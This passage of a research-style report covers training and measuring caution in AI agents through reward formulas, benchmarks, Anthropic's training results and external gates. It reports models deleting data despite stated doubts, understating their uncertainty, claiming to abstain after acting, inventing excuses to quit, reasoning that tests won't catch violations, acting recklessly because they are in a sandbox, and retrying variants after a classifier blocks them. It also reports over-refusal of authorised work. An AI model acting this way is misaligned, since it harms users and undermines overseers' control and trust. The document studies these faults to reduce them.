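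Language models classified most of the results in both investigations, and Anthropic could not check every classification by hand. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient tends to affect both conditions alike. The fall from 69% to 23% after Opus 4.7 saw a notice denying access is therefore better evidence than the 69% alone. Someone setting a risk limit can use such comparisons to decide which evidence an agent must have before it acts, but not to estimate how often it will do harm in real use.

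## What caution to train and how to reward it

The models in the 2026 incidents usually had enough information to justify stopping. Some read it selectively, and others acknowledged the danger when asked but carried on anyway. These are different faults, so a developer who wants a more careful agent has to train and measure several habits separately.

### Five habits and how to measure them

| Habit | Measurement | Example of failure |
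|---|---|---|
| Weigh evidence evenly | Compare the agent's reading of each piece of evidence with that of a fresh copy that has no task to finish, and count the errors in each direction | Trusts a "staging" label but dismisses an open connection as a glitch |
| Check before irreversible actions | Share of irreversible actions that follow a suitable, recent check | Deletes a volume without a connection test |
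| Let doubt change the action | Share of runs in which the agent acts although its own stated chance of harm is over the limit | Writes that the volume may be live, then deletes it |
| Reopen a belief after committing to a plan | Show the same contrary evidence before and after the agent settles on a plan, and compare how often it stops | Would have stopped at a customer's name in the logs an hour ago, but now ignores it |
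| Ask only when the answer could change the decision | Share of questions to which some plausible answer would change the agent's next action | Asks the owner to confirm an approval that is already on file |

An agent can pass the test that measures its doubt by understating that doubt, as Mythos 5 did when Anthropic challenged its estimates. The tester should therefore also record what the evidence supported.

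Models can recognise that an action is risky and still take it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, collected 328 simulated runs in which an agent had done something risky. When the action was described in general terms, such as deleting files to free up space without checking whether the files mattered, models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time. When models saw the full record of the run, this fell to between 60% and 88%. When models were put in the agent's place just before the risky step, only 5–26% of the runs were safe.

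The gap between recognising a risk in a record and avoiding it was no smaller for more capable models, although all the models in the study are now old. Since all 328 cases were risky, a model that called everything risky would have scored 100% on the recognition tests. The starting points also came from runs that had gone wrong, so the 5–26% does not estimate how often agents behave safely in ordinary work.

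### The reward rule

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. Suppose a correct action earns 1, a wrong one loses L, and asking earns a. If the chance of error is p, acting earns on average:

(1 − p) × 1 − p × L = 1 − p(1 + L)

Acting beats asking only if this is more than a, which means:

p < (1 − a) ÷ (1 + L)

| Reward for asking (a) | Loss for a wrong action (L) | Act only if the chance of error is below |
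|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 20% |
| 0 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 200 | 0.3% |

With no credit for asking and no penalty for errors, guessing scores better than asking unless the agent is certain to be wrong. With a = 0.8 and L = 9, the agent should ask about a volume that has only a "staging" label (2.4% risk) but delete it after a clear connection test (0.13%). The last row uses the earlier figures for the storage volume, where a correct deletion was worth 5, a wrong one lost 1,000 and asking subtracted 3. Dividing by 5 gives L = 200 and a = (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4, and the threshold matches the 0.3% limit calculated earlier.

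The reward for asking has to be the score for the whole run. If the agent could earn 0.8 for asking a question and another 1 for finishing the task, it would learn to ask about everything. Credit should also depend on the log, not the agent's final message, because Liu and colleagues found agents that acted first and then claimed to have abstained.

The agent does not need a separate reward for running checks. With a = 0.8 and L = 9, deleting a labelled volume immediately earns 0.76 on average, and asking earns 0.80. Running the connection test, then deleting the volume if the result is clear and asking if it is not, earns 0.97 minus any penalty for running the test. The agent therefore has a reason to run the test if the penalty is less than about 0.17, but no reason to run a test that provides no information.

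*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to factual questions. Most tests of language models give 1 for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so admitting ignorance is never the best choice. Of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's review, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. Under the paper's proposal, the instructions state a confidence target, t, a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. This is the reward rule with a = 0 and L = t ÷ (1 − t), which gives an error threshold of 1 − t. For example, a target of 90% means a penalty of 9 and a threshold of 10%.

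Stating the target allows a single model to perform best at every level of strictness. If the penalty is hidden, the model has to settle on one level of caution, which will be wrong for some uses. Developers could likewise state a different risk limit in each of an agent's training tasks, so that the agent learns to follow the limit it is given.

According to the paper, penalties should ideally reflect real harm, but this is impractical for general benchmarks because the harm depends on the application. An operator who knows how much harm losing a volume would do is better placed to set such penalties. The paper's framework also treats all errors as equally bad and leaves out context that is not in the prompt, so it would need some adaptation to cover hidden facts.

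Current models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, to the questions it does not answer correctly. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

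These rates measure only how models answer questions. A model that admits it doesn't know the date of a treaty might still delete a volume without testing for connections, so an operator choosing an agent would need to measure its actions directly.

### Rewarding evidence instead of luck

With a large enough penalty, gambling loses on average, but most individual gambles still earn the full reward. In a batch of 40 training tasks with "staging" volumes, there is a 38% chance that none of the volumes is live. Every task in such a batch would give more reward for skipping the connection test than for running it. Over many batches, the penalties outweigh these rewards, but this takes longer when the harm is rarer. If only one volume in 10,000 were live, an agent could train on thousands of tasks without losing data.

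Some scoring systems, including the benchmarks that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian criticise for scoring only completed tasks, never penalise an agent for gambling on facts it cannot observe. The two researchers also cite a finding that graders of web agents gave a score of zero both to an agent that abstained and to one that leaked a user's credit card details.

*StateForge* (2026) improves on this by rewarding the changes that a task requires and penalising unintended ones, without prescribing the steps. This would penalise an agent that deleted the right volume but also deleted its backups. But a careful deletion and a lucky one leave the same final state, so both still earn the same reward.

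A simulator can remove luck from the reward by scoring the agent on the evidence it had when it acted. The simulator contains a model of how the hidden fact produces the evidence, so it can calculate the chance of error, p, at that point and give a reward of 1 − p(1 + L). Deleting a volume because of its label then receives a reward of 0.76 every time, instead of usually 1 and occasionally −9. The average is the same, but the agent no longer gets the full reward for a risky action that happened to turn out well.

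Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward of this kind in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*. In one task, an agent lifts cups to find an object hidden under one of four. After it has lifted two and found both empty, the object could be under either of the others. The simulator calculates the probability for each cup and compares the agent's next action with the choice of a teacher that acts on those probabilities. Lifting another cup scores 0, and naming cup 4 scores about −7 even if the object is there.

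The researchers tested three models on three benchmarks, two of which the models had not seen in training. On average, accuracy rose by 17.1%, while training on outcomes alone left the models slightly worse than before. The agents also listed the answers they still considered possible. In turns where the evidence was insufficient and the list contained several answers, the original models committed to one 3–68% of the time, depending on the setting. Training reduced this to 0.1–2.2%.

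The training mainly taught the agents to act on their doubts. Their notes did not become consistently more accurate, and each step gathered about as much evidence as before. The share of answers they gave too early fell from 76–87% to 44–46%. The remaining early answers came partly from misreading what they saw and wrongly ruling out answers. It therefore seems possible to train an agent to act on its doubts without improving how well it weighs evidence, but an agent needs both skills.

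The method depends on a simulator that can list every possibility for the hidden fact. In these tasks, the observations contained no random errors, so the simulator only had to eliminate the possibilities that contradicted the evidence. If a connection test misses some live volumes, somebody has to measure how many it misses, and a wrong figure would train the agent to have misplaced confidence. Nobody has comparable figures for whether a manager approved something or whether a user is ill. For facts like these, a developer may have to use a simpler standard, such as whether the log contains a written approval.

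A language model can grade the evidence instead, but a grader that knows the hidden answer may reward a lucky guess and mark down an honest "it could be either". In Sin and colleagues' comparison, training with such a grader gave worse results on average and took 1.6 times as much computing time.

Rewarding checks directly has a different problem, because an agent can run a check for the credit and ignore the result. One remedy is to reward the check and the decision together. *VeriCUA* (2026) does this for a model that can inspect a computer before judging whether another agent has completed a task on it. After training, the model inspected the computer less often and missed fewer successful runs. This suggests that a reward for checking need not produce endless checks, although the model was a judge and not an agent that takes risky actions itself.

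### Designing the training tasks

Paired tasks work for training as well as testing. If half of the labelled volumes are live, an agent cannot earn much reward by always deleting or always asking. But an agent trained on this even split learns the wrong odds. Of the volumes with a clear connection test, 5% would be live, compared with 0.13% in the earlier example. With a threshold of 2%, the agent would learn to ask the owner even after a clear test. The developer can restore the original odds by giving each task with a live volume about one-fortieth the weight of the other tasks.

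The agent also needs to be able to find the hidden facts by looking, or it will learn only to ask. The facts should not always be easy to use once found. Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, examined 30 failed runs on each of two benchmarks to see what the agent knew when it made a wrong change:

| Benchmark | The agent had not obtained the fact | The agent had seen the fact but contradicted it | Other |
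|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday apps (AppWorld) | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 8 | 20 | 2 |

The overlooked fact had often appeared many steps earlier or was buried in a long response. Some training tasks should therefore show the agent the decisive fact early, among irrelevant details, and test whether it still uses the fact much later.

Other tasks should have no permitted solution. Anthropic makes these by adding a legitimate obstacle to an ordinary task. For example, the volume's owner might be away, with nobody else able to approve the deletion. Anthropic rewards the model only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. These tasks need to let the agent stop and report the obstacle without losing reward.

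Rewarding an agent for stopping can also teach it to give up. Suppose stopping always earns 0.8, and an agent can finish a hard but permitted task 60% of the time, doing no harm when it fails. Trying earns 0.6 on average, so the agent would learn to stop. An agent should therefore get full credit for stopping only when it identifies a real obstacle, and training should include some tasks that look blocked but have a permitted solution. The concern is practical, since 18.6% of the training episodes in which Anthropic's classifier flagged Mythos 5 for biased reasoning involved an invented excuse to give up.

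The largest category, at 42.1%, was reasoning that the tests would not check for a violation. If such violations earn reward, a model may learn behavior that carries over to other tasks. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. In a simplified simulation of a cyberattack on the AI platform Hugging Face, this version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight released models that Anthropic tested did. Removing exploitable flaws from ordinary training tasks may therefore be as important as adding tasks about caution.

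### Learning that nothing is real

Training tasks are mostly simulations. If a model correctly recognizes this, then acts recklessly and nothing bad happens, it could learn both that its surroundings are usually fake and that recklessness is acceptable in simulations.

Anthropic found episodes like this in Mythos 5's training. In one, the model had access to a colleague's credit card and noted that using it without clear authorisation might be financial misuse, but went ahead because it was in a sandbox. In others, it guessed passwords or made up personal information. About 0.025% of its training episodes showed this behaviour. Most were computer tasks with simulated websites, where flaws sometimes made the intended solution unavailable.

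In the affected families of tasks, the behaviour fell from 0.65% of episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training, and was down to 0.022% late in Mythos 5.1's training. This is some evidence that training did not consistently reward it. But Anthropic suspects that spending so much time in simulations may still bias models towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure.

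More realistic simulations would help, but a capable model may still recognise them. It is more dependable to give the same reward whether or not the agent thinks the task is real. An agent that loses a simulated customer's data should receive the full penalty even if it correctly worked out that the customer did not exist. In some tasks, the operator can also tell the agent that it is in a sandbox where it is allowed to destroy data, so that it learns to rely on the operator's statement and not on its own guess.

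### Evidence from Anthropic's training

To measure biased reasoning, Anthropic wrote 12 simulated scenarios, such as publishing a malicious package during a security exercise, and ran each one five times per model. A language model scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Explaining away evidence that a target was real, for example, received a high score.

| Model | Median | Mean (approximate) |
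|---|---|---|
| Seven earlier models, from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 | 5–7 | 4.5–5.9 |
| Mythos Preview | 1 | 2.4 |
| Mythos 5 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 | 1.6 |

The newest models did best, though Mythos 5 did worse than the earlier Mythos Preview. Opus 5's mean score improved from 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.9 midway and 1.7 late in training. Mythos 5.1 already scored 1.9 early on and ended at 1.6. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely during this training, so the improvement apparently came from changes made for other reasons.

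Anthropic designed only 12 scenarios, and it aimed them at biased reasoning it had already seen, so they may make the models that inspired them look worse. The rate of milder excuses in the training logs also predicted the scores poorly. It stayed at about 2.5–2.7% of Opus 5's episodes throughout training, while the model's score on the simulated scenarios improved greatly.

Anthropic also tested the effect of its alignment environments, which include the tasks with no permitted solution. Early versions of a few were ready when it was training Mythos 5, but weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. Anthropic trained one version of the model with them and another without them but with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable,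 and Anthropic released it as Mythos 5.

Anthropic now considers this a mistake and no longer thinks the environments were a major cause of laziness. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model saved midway through reinforcement learning, which had a mean biased-reasoning score of 5.2, and trained it with a broader set of alignment environments. The score fell to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This is the best available evidence that training can reduce the fault, because both versions started from the same copy. However, it is one comparison on the same kind of simulated scenario, and the versions may have differed in other ways, such as the penalty for questions.

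Other recent work trains models to ask or abstain. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a small model to decline unanswerable questions and name the missing information. The model improved at both without getting worse at answerable questions, but it only answered questions and took no actions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) is closer to the storage problem. Its agent asks only when the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and help the agent use tools better.

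### Excess caution

An agent that asks about every deletion does no harm by deleting, but it leaves work undone and gets people used to approving requests without reading them. Such caution can also make later agents less safe, as when Anthropic left the alignment environments out of Mythos 5's training. A developer who measures only harm may not notice excess caution until users complain, and may then remove useful caution along with the excess.

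Excess caution therefore needs its own limit. One possible requirement is that when the agent already has all the evidence and approvals it needs, it must complete at least 95% of tasks without asking. By the earlier calculation, about 60 such tasks without an unnecessary stop would support the claim that the agent meets this requirement.

The quality of an agent's explanations is a poor substitute for this measure. Clear explanations make necessary stops more useful, but an agent that gives them may still stop when it does not need to. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also counted how often an agent that stopped named the specific thing that was missing. With no special policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 95% of its stops and Llama 3.1 8B in 49%, but Claude carried out only 25% of authorised tasks, while Llama carried out 92%.

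A penalty for unnecessary questions has to be based on what the agent knew when it asked. If an agent asks about a volume that has only a "staging" label, then 97.6% of the time a well-informed owner will reply that it is unused. Penalizing every question that gets a "yes, go ahead" would punish nearly all of these questions, even though the agent was right to ask. Like rewarding a lucky gamble, this would base the reward on the outcome instead of the evidence the agent had.

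### External gates and trained habits

Training can make an agent more likely to behave well, but can't guarantee that it will. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian therefore argue for gates, such as the external checks on tool calls in their experiment. A gate checks for the required approval every time, regardless of the model's reasoning, and misleading text in the model's history does not change the gate's code. The operator can also make a gate stricter for one tool without retraining the model.

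Tang and colleagues' results support adding a separate check. They had the agent's own model review each proposed action after converting the record of the run into a short general description. Averaged over eight models, the share of safe runs rose from 14% to 69%, compared with 45% when they only added safety instructions to the prompt. The 55.3% reduction in risky actions reported in the paper's abstract is in percentage points. Nearly a third of runs with the check were still unsafe, and these figures do not show how often the reviewer would block a harmless action.

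In ACCORD, the method developed by Jiang and colleagues, a second agent reviews every action the main agent proposes that would change something. It pauses the action, searches the history for relevant facts and looks up missing ones without changing anything. It then either approves the action or sends back the conflicting evidence without its own opinion, so the main agent has to respond to the facts.

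With GPT-5-mini, ACCORD raised the share of completed tasks from 42.0% to 62.6% on the harder part of AppWorld, and it improved a stronger model's results by 10.8 points. By contrast, having GPT-5-mini criticise and refine its own proposed actions lowered its score on the easier part from 63.7% to 60.1%. Neither method required training. AppWorld measures task completion, not harm, but an agent that checks what is in a shopping cart before ordering will also avoid some harmful mistakes.

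The main argument against relying on gates is that many also depend on a model's judgment. Anthropic tested whether the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which can block risky actions, would have stopped three of the summer's cyber incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic thinks the research model's run may have looked too much like an ordinary security exercise. A program that looks up an approval in a register avoids this weakness, but it covers only the tools and facts its author listed.

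An agent's habits also determine what it does after a gate blocks it. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information, while Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action. The classifier often blocked these simple variations too, but a more capable agent might find a route that the gate does not cover. Before relying on a gate, an operator should therefore test the agent on tasks where the gate blocks its first attempt but leaves another route to the same harm unguarded.
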